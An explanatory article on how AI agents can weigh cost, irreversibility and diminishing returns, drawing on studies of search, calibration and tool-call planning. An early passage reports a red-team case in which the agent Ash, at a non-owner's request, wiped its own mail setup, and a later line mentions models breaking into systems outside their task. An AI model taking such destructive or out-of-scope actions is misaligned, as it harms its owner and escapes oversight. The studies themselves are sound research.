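# How AI Agents Can Weigh Cost, Irreversibility and Diminishing Returns When Choosing Actions

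## What an agent weighs when it chooses an action

An AI agent is a language model, or another learned system, that pursues a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files, sending mail or making payments. Every action uses resources. Some actions have effects the agent can't reverse, and a tenth search rarely adds as much as the first. People doing the same work usually account for all this without much thought, but agents often don't. Researchers have therefore proposed expressing these considerations as numbers or labels and building them into the agent's instructions, its training or the software around it.

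*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to get a handful of agents to make mistakes. The agents ran on isolated servers and had email accounts, chat channels and the power to run any command. One case, from February 2026, involved Ash, an agent that belonged to a researcher named Chris. His colleague Natalie, who had no authority over Ash, asked it to keep secret a made-up password she had emailed to it. Ash agreed but then revealed in a chat channel that a secret existed, and Natalie asked it to delete the email.

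The mail program had no delete command, so Ash listed four options. It could reset the whole account, though "this would delete ALL emails, not just one", act as if the message did not exist, or try the mail website again through a browser, which had been unreliable. Natalie could also delete the message from her own sent folder, which Ash called the cleanest solution. She asked for the reset. Ash looked for other tools, then offered the reset again as a "nuclear" option. Natalie approved it, Ash asked her to confirm, and she approved it again. Ash then ran the command, which wiped its local mail setup and left it without access to its mail. Chris found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and he had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

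Shapira and colleagues call the response disproportionate. They point out that Ash could have asked Natalie to change her password, which would have made the email harmless. They compare the failure to the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of working out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. On their reading, Ash missed that removing the mail application would take it away from the owner too. They aimed to show that such failures happen, and one case cannot show how often. Deletions by commercial coding agents raise the same concern outside the laboratory.

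### Cost, irreversibility and diminishing returns

The action cost is what an action uses up, in money, time, computation or human attention. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, a 2025 paper on search agents, gives a narrow version in money. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) adds the price of the text the model processes to the price of each outside request:

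total cost = token cost + Σ (number of calls to tool *i* × price per call of tool *i*)

Tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. The two terms rise and fall together, because the model has to read whatever a search returns. By this measure, Ash's reset used almost nothing. But the formula has no term for human attention, and the reset took up Chris's attention after the command had finished.

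An irreversible action is one whose effects the agent cannot undo with the means it has. Ash very probably could not reinstall the mail software, because the first installation had run into the next day and had needed help from people and a second AI tool. The command was therefore irreversible for Ash, but only a nuisance for its owner, Chris, who could reinstall the software.

Returns diminish when each repetition of an action adds less than the one before. Ash's last request for confirmation is an example. Natalie had asked for the reset and then approved it, so another yes from her added very little. Ash had not yet asked Chris, and doing so might well have settled the matter.

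An agent needs to weigh these quantities separately, because an action can do badly on one and well on another. Ash's reset cost little but could not be undone. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a comparison that includes an expensive action that did no harm. Given the same prompt, one model spent 20 minutes and $9 on a computer game that did not work, and with more elaborate software around it spent six hours and $200 on a game that did. A spending limit of $50 would have blocked the working game but allowed Ash's reset. A ban on irreversible actions would have blocked the reset, but it would not prevent waste. Shapira and colleagues also told two agents to keep replying to each other, and the pair went on for about an hour (nine days in an earlier version of the text). The exchange left nothing to undo except a background job,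 but it used computation that nobody needed.

### What an agent consists of

A language model by itself only generates text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. In the usual loop, as *SkVM* (2026) describes it, the model receives a task, reasons about it, makes a tool call, reads the result and reasons again until the task is done. A tool call is a request to an outside program, such as a search, a file edit or a payment.

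The model writes the request for a call, and the software around it, called the harness, runs the call and returns the result. The harness can also limit or refuse the request. Ash's harness was OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to chat channels, memory and tools. Harnesses also make a large difference to how well a model performs tasks. On one set of 50 programming tasks that Gertler and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% in one harness and 12% in another.

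The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has seen so far. In a language-model agent, this rule is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than written out by a person. The agent's next action depends on both these parameters and the text the harness gives the model.

### How training shapes the policy

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that actions from high-scoring attempts become more likely. The reward is hard to use alone because success on an easy question means less than success on a hard one, so training also needs a baseline, which is an estimate of how well the model would normally do. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method,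 trains a separate model to estimate this baseline, typically one about as large as the main one.

A team at the Chinese company DeepSeek found a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same question several times, 64 times in DeepSeek's own experiments, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. An attempt with reward *r* then gets an "advantage" of

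A = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model makes four attempts and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four are right, each right attempt gets only +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. The method also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

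This arithmetic can reinforce wasted tool calls. In the basic version, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage, so if a right answer came after one useful search and nine useless ones, training strengthens all ten. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each step, but it requires a model able to judge steps. When all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) tries to fix this by making the attempts more varied. If the reward counts only correct answers and all four attempts in a group are correct, training does not favour an attempt that used one search over an attempt that used twenty.

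### The value of information

An agent can decide how many searches to make by estimating the value of information, a concept decision theory has used since the 1960s. This value is how much better the agent expects to do by learning something first than by deciding now. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that can either ask their user a question or commit, which means to stop gathering information and take the final action.

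Write *b* for the agent's present beliefs and V(*b*) for the expected worth of the best action it could take on them. A question *q* has several possible answers *y*, and each would move the agent to new beliefs *b*<sub>y</sub>. Then

VoI(*q*) = Σ p(*y*) V(*b*<sub>y</sub>) − V(*b*)

where p(*y*) is the probability of answer *y*. Subtract the cost of asking, *c*, and what remains is the question's net value. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and if no question has a net value above zero, it commits. Because V always refers to the best action available, information that could not change the agent's choice is worth nothing. If a traveller will take the cheapest flight whatever the airline, an agent gains nothing by asking which airlines she likes.

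The same calculation applies to searches. Suppose an agent's answer is 70% likely to be right. A first search would raise this to 85% and a second to 88%, and each search uses resources worth 5% of the value of a correct answer.

| Searches made | Chance of a right answer | Cost so far | Expected net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.78 |

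The first search adds 0.15 and carries a penalty of 0.05, so it is worth doing. The second adds 0.03 with the same penalty, so the agent should answer without it. The 85% is an average over what the search might find. Perhaps half the time it finds a clear source that leaves the answer 97% likely to be right, and half the time it finds a vague one that leaves it at 73%.

The stakes matter as much as the odds. Dong and colleagues valued a correct guess in an animal game at 1 and a correct medical diagnosis at 10. If the answer in the table were such a diagnosis, and a search still cost 0.05 on the same scale, the second search would add 0.30 and be well worth making. A rule such as "stop at 85% confidence" would stop at the same point in both cases, which is their main objection to confidence thresholds. In their mixed game of animals and diagnoses, at a cost of 0.01 per question, their method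 scored 14.14 and the best tuned threshold scored 11.49. Across all their tasks, it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. Those are good results, but the experimenters had fixed the value of each outcome in advance and allowed only questions with a short list of possible answers, and neither condition held for Ash's mailbox.

Looking one step ahead, as this method does, is also safe only when returns diminish. Suppose the first search finds the name of a document and raises the chance of success from 70% to 71%, while the second opens the document and raises it to 90%. If each search deducts 0.05, the agent would skip the first search and stay at 0.70, although doing both would give 0.80. *ToolGate* (2026) notes that a single run shows what happened with the call or without it, never both, so it is hard to check afterwards whether a call was worth making. Irreversible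 actions complicate the calculation further, because waiting then has the added value of keeping an option open.

### Where the quantities can go

The easiest place to put such numbers is the prompt, the text the model reads before it acts. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) states the cost of a web search in the search tool's description, and one version also states the number of calls left. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studies the choice between looking something up and answering immediately. It uses a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the final reward once for each lookup. Putting numbers in the prompt requires no training or new software, but the model can still ignore them.

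A developer can instead build the quantities into the reward, for example by subtracting a small penalty for every tool call during training. That would break the tie between the four correct attempts above. The penalty influences every later run without adding anything to the prompt.

A third place to do this weighing is in a planner, which works out a sequence of actions in advance, or a controller, a separate program or small model that chooses what kind of action the main model takes next. Dong and colleagues use this approach. In their method, the language model supplies the probabilities, and a fixed procedure compares the net values and decides whether to ask or commit.

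The harness can also stop a run at a time limit or a budget, and its permission rules can allow some actions, hold others for a person's approval and forbid the rest. Gertler and colleagues distinguish these rules from written instructions, which a model reads but nothing enforces. They also separate permissions from sandboxing, which isolates the agent's machine, because a process in an intact sandbox can still destroy whatever else is inside it. Ash's case fits this description. Its virtual machine kept it away from everyone's personal computers, but Shapira and colleagues had removed the default restrictions on tools and had set aside OpenClaw's advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. A rule that held every account reset for the owner's approval would have stopped the command, whatever Natalie wrote, but someone would have had to think of resets beforehand.

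Gertler and colleagues describe preliminary experiments in which OpenAI reported that its models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and system prompt. Because the harness and the prompt changed together, their effects cannot be separated using this figure.

In all four places, the proposals aim to make the quantities explicit, which means expressing each as a number or label that a person can read and change and that some step in the decision uses. If the charge for a search in the table rises from 0.05 to 0.20, an agent that follows the rule stops searching, while an agent that only learned in training to search once or twice carries on as before. The reward is partly explicit, because the developer can see the charge during training, but afterwards it survives only as learned behavior. Ash's repeated requests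 for confirmation look like this kind of behavior, sensible but directed at the wrong person. Ash also warned in plain words that all the emails would be lost, but no step in the software used the warning to decide whether to stop.

An explicit estimate can still be wrong. Suppose the agent in the table puts its chance of being right at 70% when the true figure is 84%, and a search would raise it only to 85%. An agent following the rule will search, giving up 0.05 to gain 0.01.

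## Giving an agent probabilities and costs in its prompt

To decide whether another search is worth its cost, an agent needs to know how likely its current answer is to be right, and language models estimate this poorly. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, a method designed by Wenxuan Ding, Nicholas Tomlin and Greg Durrett of New York University, a separate estimator calculates the probabilities, the developer sets the costs, and both go into the model's prompt before it chooses an action. The method assumes that models can already reason about the trade-off and mainly lack the numbers. In tests, it helped far more on a puzzle about boxes than on factual questions or data files in unknown formats.

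### Pandora's box

The puzzle descends from one in economics. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined Pandora facing a row of closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a fee for opening it. She can open as many as she likes, and when she stops she keeps the best prize she has found. Weitzman gave every box a reservation price, which is the sure sum that would leave her indifferent between taking that sum and opening the box. If a box holds a prize *R* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, and opening it takes a fee *c* but no time, then

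reservation price = *R* − *c* / *p*

A box that costs 10 to open and has an even chance of holding 100 therefore has a reservation price of 80. Pandora should open the boxes from the highest reservation price down, and stop once her best prize exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box.

This order can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop a safe technology that saves either 55 or 100, or a risky one that saves 240 one time in five and otherwise nothing. The safe one is cheaper and quicker to develop and saves more on average. The firm should still start with the risky one because a success there would end the search, though the advantage is small (56.3 against 55.9).

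Ding, Tomlin and Durrett simplify the prizes and change the penalty for checking. Exactly one box holds a prize, worth 1, and each box has a known probability of holding it. At each step the agent either checks a box or commits to one, which ends the game. Each check multiplies the prize's value by a discount factor, γ, so at γ = 0.8 a correct choice after two checks earns 0.64.

The agent may also commit to a box it has never opened, which Weitzman's Pandora could not do. This option can complicate the search. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) describes a case with three boxes in which the best box to open second depends on the prize in the first. This difficulty doesn't arise when there is a single prize of known size, because finding it ends the search, so an agent that is still searching has seen only empty boxes.

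Let *q* be the probability of the likeliest box, and let V be what the rest of the game is worth if that box turns out to be empty. Then

value of committing = *q*

value of checking = γ × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × V)

For example, three boxes might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the agent checks the first and finds it empty, the chances of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. At γ = 0.8, a second check would show which box is right and be worth 0.8, which beats 0.6 for guessing, so V is 0.8. Checking the first box is then worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72, against 0.50 for guessing immediately, so the agent should check. At γ = 0.4, the second check would be worth only 0.4, so the agent would guess instead and V is 0.6. Checking the first box is then worth 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.32, which is less than 0.50, so the agent should guess immediately.

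*Calibrate-Then-Act* reduces this to a rule: commit if the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise check. The first half always holds, because even a check that was certain to find the prize would be worth only γ. The second half is an approximation. At γ = 0.55, the most likely of the three boxes has a probability of 0.50, so the rule calls for checking, but checking is worth 0.44 and guessing 0.50. With these boxes, checking is better than guessing only when γ is above about 0.62. The algorithm in the paper's appendix runs the full calculation and handles such cases correctly. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett scored the model against that algorithm.

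### An 8-billion-parameter model plays the game

The model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It played 100 games with three boxes each and discount factors between 0 and 1. The prompt always included the discount factor. The experiment varied whether the prompt also included the probabilities, and whether the model could write out its reasoning before acting.

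| What the model had | Games played optimally | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| The optimal algorithm | 100% | 0.649 |

The main result is the jump from 23% to 94%, but the 23% reflects missing information more than poor judgment. Without the probabilities, the boxes look identical, and nobody could know which one to pick. In one game the paper prints, the boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ was 0.2. The model that could not see the probabilities correctly worked out that it should guess immediately, but it had no grounds for preferring any box.

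The jump from 20% to 94% is more informative, because both versions had the same numbers. With reasoning off, the model in that game checked the 4% box, then the 68% box, found both empty and guessed the third. By then even a correct guess could earn only 0.04. With reasoning on, it compared the expected reward of 0.68 for guessing with 0.192 for checking, and guessed the most likely box. So a small model can do this arithmetic when it is given exact probabilities and allowed to reason, but real tasks don't come with exact probabilities.

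### Estimating and correcting the probabilities

For factual questions, the unknown is whether the model can answer without looking anything up. The method begins by asking the model how confident it is. The raw reply is close to useless as a probability because it is badly calibrated. A well-calibrated model would be right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, Qwen3-8B's error was 0.618. The model answers about 23% of these questions correctly without looking anything up, so an error that large would fit an average stated confidence of roughly 84%.

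Ding, Tomlin and Durrett then correct the model's stated confidence using isotonic regression. On a separate set of questions, they fit a curve that maps each level of stated confidence to the success rate observed there. The curve can take any shape as long as it never falls as confidence rises. If the model's "90%" answers were right 30% of the time, the curve would replace 90% with 30%. This correction cut the calibration error to 0.029. The corrected number then goes into the prompt with the discount factor. Finally, the developer can also train the model with GRPO on the discounted reward, keeping the estimates in the prompt during and after training.

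Other work also supports correcting the confidence that models state. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 frontier models for their confidence and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate under all three methods tested, although the scores still helped to rank likely successes above likely failures. Training can also correct an agent's stated confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training it on actual outcomes cut the calibration error from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the average stated confidence fell from 0.475 to 0.163 or less.

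A low calibration error doesn't make an estimate useful, though. A program that put the chance at 23% for every PopQA question would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help an agent decide which questions to look up. The agent needs estimates that are right on average and also differ between the questions it can answer without a lookup and the ones it can't.

### Looking things up

The rule for question answering is simpler than the one for boxes, because the agent makes one choice. Let *p*<sub>direct</sub> be its chance of answering correctly from memory, and *p*<sub>lookup</sub> its chance after reading a retrieved document. It should retrieve when

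γ × *p*<sub>lookup</sub> ≥ *p*<sub>direct</sub>

With a 58% chance of success after retrieval and a 25% chance from memory, looking something up pays if γ is at least 0.43.

The test used 1,000 PopQA questions, each with a discount factor drawn between 0.1 and 0.65, so looking up an answer reduced the reward by at least 35%.

| Policy | Questions looked up | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
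| Always retrieve | 100% | 0.578 | 0.213 |
| Model decides, no reasoning | 97.7% | 0.619 | 0.244 |
| Model decides, with reasoning | 61.4% | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| The same, with its estimated chance in the prompt | 65.3% | 0.512 | 0.293 |

The estimate added 0.010 to the reward, while letting the model reason had added 0.039, about four times as much. The improvement is clearer in a plot of the individual decisions, where lookups show little pattern without the estimate but line up fairly well along the rule's boundary with it. These better decisions probably added little reward because a wrong choice near the boundary loses little. The paper reports significance tests for its file experiment but not for this difference, so the gain could be partly luck.

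A rough calculation from the table's averages suggests that a program that retrieved whenever γ was above 0.39, regardless of the question, would have earned about 0.26. The model's own reasoning about each question and the estimate together added around 0.03.

Part of the problem is that *p*<sub>lookup</sub> is a single average for the whole set of questions, while the estimate of *p*<sub>direct</sub> varies from question to question. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of answering each of two questions correctly without a lookup, and a lookup would raise one chance to 90% and lower the other to 10%. The average after a lookup is 50%, so at γ = 0.6 the rule recommends retrieving both times, even though the second lookup makes a correct answer less likely. The same average would stay in the prompt even if the source stopped working.

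In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated environment, up to a chosen point, then tried each available action from there: continuing, handing over to an expert or quitting. When a predictor put the risk of failure above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, so a high risk of failure did not show whether help would work. Correcting the agent's confidence scores cut their calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change the quality of the decisions. When the researchers instead trained the predictor on what handing over would achieve, the average loss relative to the best available action fell from 0.513 to 0.094.

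The proof that recalibration cannot help covers systems that can choose their own cut-off, so it does not apply directly to a rule that compares a probability with a cost. Under the retrieval rule, an agent that reports 84% confidence when the true figure is 23% will hardly ever look anything up, and recalibration fixes that. But recalibration cannot distinguish between two questions to which the model gave the same confidence.

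Predicting whether a lookup will improve an answer seems to be harder than predicting whether the model needs help. *To Call or Not to Call* describes small classifiers that make these predictions from a model's internal state. The classifiers that predicted need were generally more accurate than the model's own reports, but those that predicted improvement were not reliable.

### Reading files

In the third experiment, the agent must answer a question about a data file, such as which user has the highest score, given only the file's name. To read the file, it must get three settings right: the character that separates the columns (a comma, a semicolon or a tab), the quotation mark, and whether to skip a header row. It can run a test that reveals one setting, run code that tries to read the file, or answer. Tests and code runs have separate discounts, which the experiment varied so that one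 code run was equivalent to half a test, one test, two tests or four.

File names contain clues. For example, "eu" in a name suggests semicolons. A very small language model with 4.4 million parameters learned these patterns from 1,400 training files and supplied probabilities for each setting. It picked the right option 67% of the time. The average rewards below are from 300 test files, each tried at all four price ratios.

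| | Without estimates | With estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| After training | 0.259 | 0.268 |

Nearly all the answers were correct after training (99.7% without estimates and 99.1% with them), so the difference comes from how many tests and how much code each agent ran. The agent with estimates ran fewer tests per file (1.98 instead of 2.13) and slightly more code.

Perhaps the most useful finding is that the agent trained without estimates settled into running a test before its first attempt at code, whatever the prices. It did not learn when to skip the test, even though the prompt stated the prices, the reward depended on them, and training covered 1,400 files at four price ratios. The agent trained with estimates sometimes went straight to code when code was cheap. Its advantage over the other agent was 0.022 when a code run cost half as much as a test and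 0.012 when the two cost the same. When code was more expensive, testing first was sensible anyway, and the two agents did equally well.

Fixed scripts did well too. One script used the estimates and always tried code first, and the trained agent significantly beat it only when a code run cost as much as four tests. At that cost, a script that always tested first did as well as the agent. The agent's advantage is that nobody had to choose the right script for each cost in advance.

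The trained agent did not always use the estimates well. In a run that the paper presents as an example of cost-aware reasoning, the estimates gave an 85% chance that the separator was a semicolon, a 59% chance for the more likely quotation mark and a 61% chance that there was no header row to skip. The agent tested the separator and the quotation mark, which left a 61% chance that its first code run would work, unless it ran a third test. Testing the quotation mark and the header row instead would have carried the same penalty and left an 85% chance. In its own example, the agent trained without estimates also began by testing the separator and the quotation mark.

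### From the puzzle to real tasks

Relative to the starting reward, the estimates raised the average by 31% on the boxes, 3.5% on questions, and 3.5% to 5% on files. The comparison on the boxes favored the estimates, because the model had no other clues. In the other two tasks, the model could already judge whether a question was familiar and infer that a file called "race_tsv_sas.tsv" probably used tabs. The estimates there repeated some of this information and contained errors. The box puzzle shows that the model can reason from good numbers, and the later experiments suggest that getting such numbers is the larger problem.

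Ding, Tomlin and Durrett tested this by making the estimates for the files less accurate. When they swapped the probabilities in 40% of the predictions, accuracy dropped from 67% to 52% and the trained agent's reward fell from 0.269 to 0.251. Giving every option an equal probability also produced 0.251. They take the gradual decline as a sign that the method tolerates error. But the agent trained with no estimates earned 0.259, so estimates this inaccurate were worse than none. A plausible reason is that the prompt presents the numbers as how likely each format is in practice, which encourages the model to trust them over its own reading of the file name. Estimates that put 95% on a wrong option lowered the reward to 0.203, below the untrained model's 0.229. A developer who can't check the estimates against real outcomes might do better to leave them out.

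### Whether other models act on the numbers

All three experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model, and results from other models are mixed. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters similar information, namely the probability that an answer was correct and a threshold below which they should decline to give it. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. In a related test, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changed how often the models abstained, but adding one line that told them to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. In the first test, Moon read each choice from the probabilities of two answer letters, so the models could not reason in writing. That resembles the condition in which Qwen3-8B played only 20%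 of its games optimally, so the two results may not conflict.

Reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, however. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) told ten models, including several reasoning models, that a correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% sure. The models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose to 100. Wang and colleagues then used software to apply this rule to each model's stated confidence. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 mini's adjusted score from −0.537 to −0.087. Always abstaining would have scored 0, so the model's stated confidence was too high.

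Those models had to solve a hard problem, judge their own answer and apply a scoring rule in one reply, whereas the box game only requires the decision. Moon cites earlier experiments in which frontier models chose better when the decision was a separate task. Models do use their confidence to some extent. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, gave its own confidence about two thirds of the weight it should have had relative to a threshold in its instructions.

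Larger models can presumably do the arithmetic at least as well as Qwen3-8B, but they still misjudge when they need help. *To Call or Not to Call* tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on writing descriptions of people and things, with web search available. The model scored 0.85 with no searches, 0.86 when it had to search for every item, and 0.85 when it decided for itself. Choosing the better result for each item in hindsight would have scored 0.94, though no agent could count on reaching that. GPT-5.5 searched for about as many items as it should have (32%, compared with 39% in the hindsight selection), but largely for the wrong ones. A good estimate for each item could help even a model that reasons well decide when to search.

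Putting a price in the prompt also doesn't stop an agent from overspending. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gave strong models a hard budget and reported what remained after every tool call, but they still often exceeded it by retrying repeatedly and exploring unproductively. For a choice as simple as the retrieval rule, a developer who has the three numbers can have the harness compare them and decide. Leaving the decision to the model makes more sense in a task like file reading, where the agent must weigh many possible sequences of tests and code runs, and each result changes what is worth doing next.

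## Planning the cheapest sequence of tool calls

An agent choosing between searching and answering compares two numbers. In a longer task, each call affects which calls the agent can make next, so the agent has to compare whole sequences. The cheapest next call may not belong to the cheapest sequence, and prices can change before the agent finishes.

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of planning. The agent must find a destination, hotel or restaurant that fits a user's request. It records the user's preferences, searches for candidates, filters them one or more times and selects one, always in that order. Some tools do one of these steps, and others do several consecutive steps in a single call. Every valid sequence leads to the same answer, so price is the only reason to prefer one over another.

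### A small task by hand

In a task with four steps, A to D, a tool named BC does steps B and C in one call. CostBench excludes the tool that would do the whole task at once, so seven sequences are possible. The prices here are invented.

| Sequence | Price of each call | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 20 + 18 + 22 + 19 | 79 |
| AB, C, D | 37 + 22 + 19 | 78 |
| A, BC, D | 20 + 39 + 19 | 78 |
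| ABC, D | 59 + 19 | 78 |
| A, B, CD | 20 + 18 + 39 | 77 |
| AB, CD | 37 + 39 | 76 |
| A, BCD | 20 + 54 | 74 |

An agent that always makes the cheapest available call ends up with the most expensive sequence, at 79. Choosing the call with the lowest price per step reduces the total to 76, but still misses the cheapest sequence. Under this rule, the agent chooses AB first, because it costs 18.5 per step against 20 for A, and then CD. The cheapest sequence is A followed by BCD, but A looks like poor value unless the agent also considers the price of BCD.

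Suppose the price of BCD rises to 62 just after the agent has called A. If the agent keeps to its plan, it pays 82 in total. If it checks the prices again, it switches to B and CD and pays 77 in total. It can no longer finish for 76, because it has already paid for A.

Liu and colleagues find the correct sequence with Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network. Each point in this network is a set of information the agent could hold, each link is a tool call, and the link's length is the call's price. A program does this almost instantly, but a model that lists the sequences in writing has more trouble, because there are 15 of them with five steps and 127 with eight.

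### Results with fixed prices

In the experiments, each single-step tool had a random price between 15 and 25. A tool that combined steps cost the sum of those steps' prices, plus or minus a small random amount, so a rule such as "make fewer calls" didn't help. Liu and colleagues tested ten models on 381 requests, prompting them to write out every sequence, add up the prices and choose the lowest total. The table shows six of the models and the price-per-step rule.

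| Model | Cheapest sequence, 5 steps | Cheapest sequence, 8 steps | Average overspending, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 74.8% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 35.2% | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.8% | – | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 6.3% | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.9% | – | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | – | 1.18 |
| Price-per-step rule | 10.8% | 3.4% | 0.27 |

Models that wrote out a larger share of the possible sequences more often found the cheapest one, which helps explain the drop at eight steps. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones probably do better, given GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4o.

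The price-per-step rule nearly always picks the wrong sequence, but the last column shows that it overspends by only about 0.3% on a five-step task, which costs about 100 units. One unnecessary call at 20 units wastes over seventy times as much. Excluding runs with repeated or unnecessary calls reduces DeepSeek-V3.1's overspending from 2.22 to 0.20. So most of the waste came from agents losing track of what they had already done, and very little from choosing the wrong sequence. When the experimenters made the price differences larger, the models found the cheapest sequence more often.

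A developer could also leave this calculation to software. Liu and colleagues object that an algorithm can't interpret a vague request, but in CostBench the request matters only at the first step, so a model could interpret it and a planner could choose the remaining calls. This works only if the prices and the order of the steps are known in advance, which they seldom are in open-ended research.

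### Results when prices or tools change

CostBench can also interrupt a task in four ways. A tool the agent tries to use may fail and become unavailable, the user may change their preferences, all the prices may change, or some of the tools that combine steps may disappear. The agent receives a message about only the first two. The task always remains possible, and the correct answer becomes the cheapest way to finish from the agent's current state.

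Price changes lowered performance the most. GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence about 20 percentage points less often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost 40 points less often. In the hardest setting with changing prices, GPT-5 succeeded only 34.9% of the time. Failed tools altered the best sequence more than new prices did, yet they lowered the two models' scores by only about 5 to 10 points. This is probably because an agent gets an error message when a tool fails but has to notice a new price for itself. If so, a harness that reported price changes to the agent might recover much of the loss.

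### Budgets and prices

The agents in CostBench have to finish the task, so prices affect how they do it but never whether they should keep spending. Many developers set a budget instead. A budget caps what an agent may spend, while a price determines whether a particular expense is worthwhile. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, combine the two in one formula. If a right answer is worth *R*, the agent spends *C* and its budget is *B*, the run is worth

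*R* − λ*C* if the answer is right and *C* ≤ *B*

−λ*C* if the answer is wrong and *C* ≤ *B*

−∞ if *C* > *B*

The weight λ sets how much each unit of spending counts against the result. When λ is 1, a search that costs more than it is expected to add isn't worth making, whether the budget is $5 or $500. When λ is 0, the agent should make any helpful search the budget allows, because unspent money has no value.

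When several tasks share a budget, such as $100 for a hundred questions, each dollar spent on one task has a "shadow price", which is what it could have achieved on the others. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* argues that the usual ways of calculating shadow prices don't suit tool calls within a single task, because they ignore how much one call's value depends on the calls that follow it.

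### Showing an agent its budget

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, researchers from Google and the University of California, Santa Barbara, in effect set λ to zero and look for the highest accuracy within a fixed number of searches and page visits. Their Budget Tracker adds a line after each tool result showing how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. The prompt also advises the agent on what to do at each budget level. With at least 70% of the budget left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once. Between 10% and 30%, it should send one focused query, and below 10% it should make a call only if essential.

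The tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. The figures below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web research questions. The limit applies separately to searches and page visits.

| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
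| Standard | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| Standard | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

The researchers emphasize that the tracker matched the standard agent's accuracy with a tenth of the limit and at 31% lower cost. But when both had a limit of 10, the agent with the tracker cost 31% more than the standard agent, so the tracker helped the agent use its allowance rather than save money. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the running count from that of the advice.

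The benefit was much larger on 500 software repairs with a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. With a limit of 50 calls, the tracker raised the share of successful repairs from 36.8% to 55.4% at almost the same cost. With a limit of 70, it raised the share from 63.0% to 70.0%. Agents that couldn't see the 50-call limit probably reached it before finishing their repairs.

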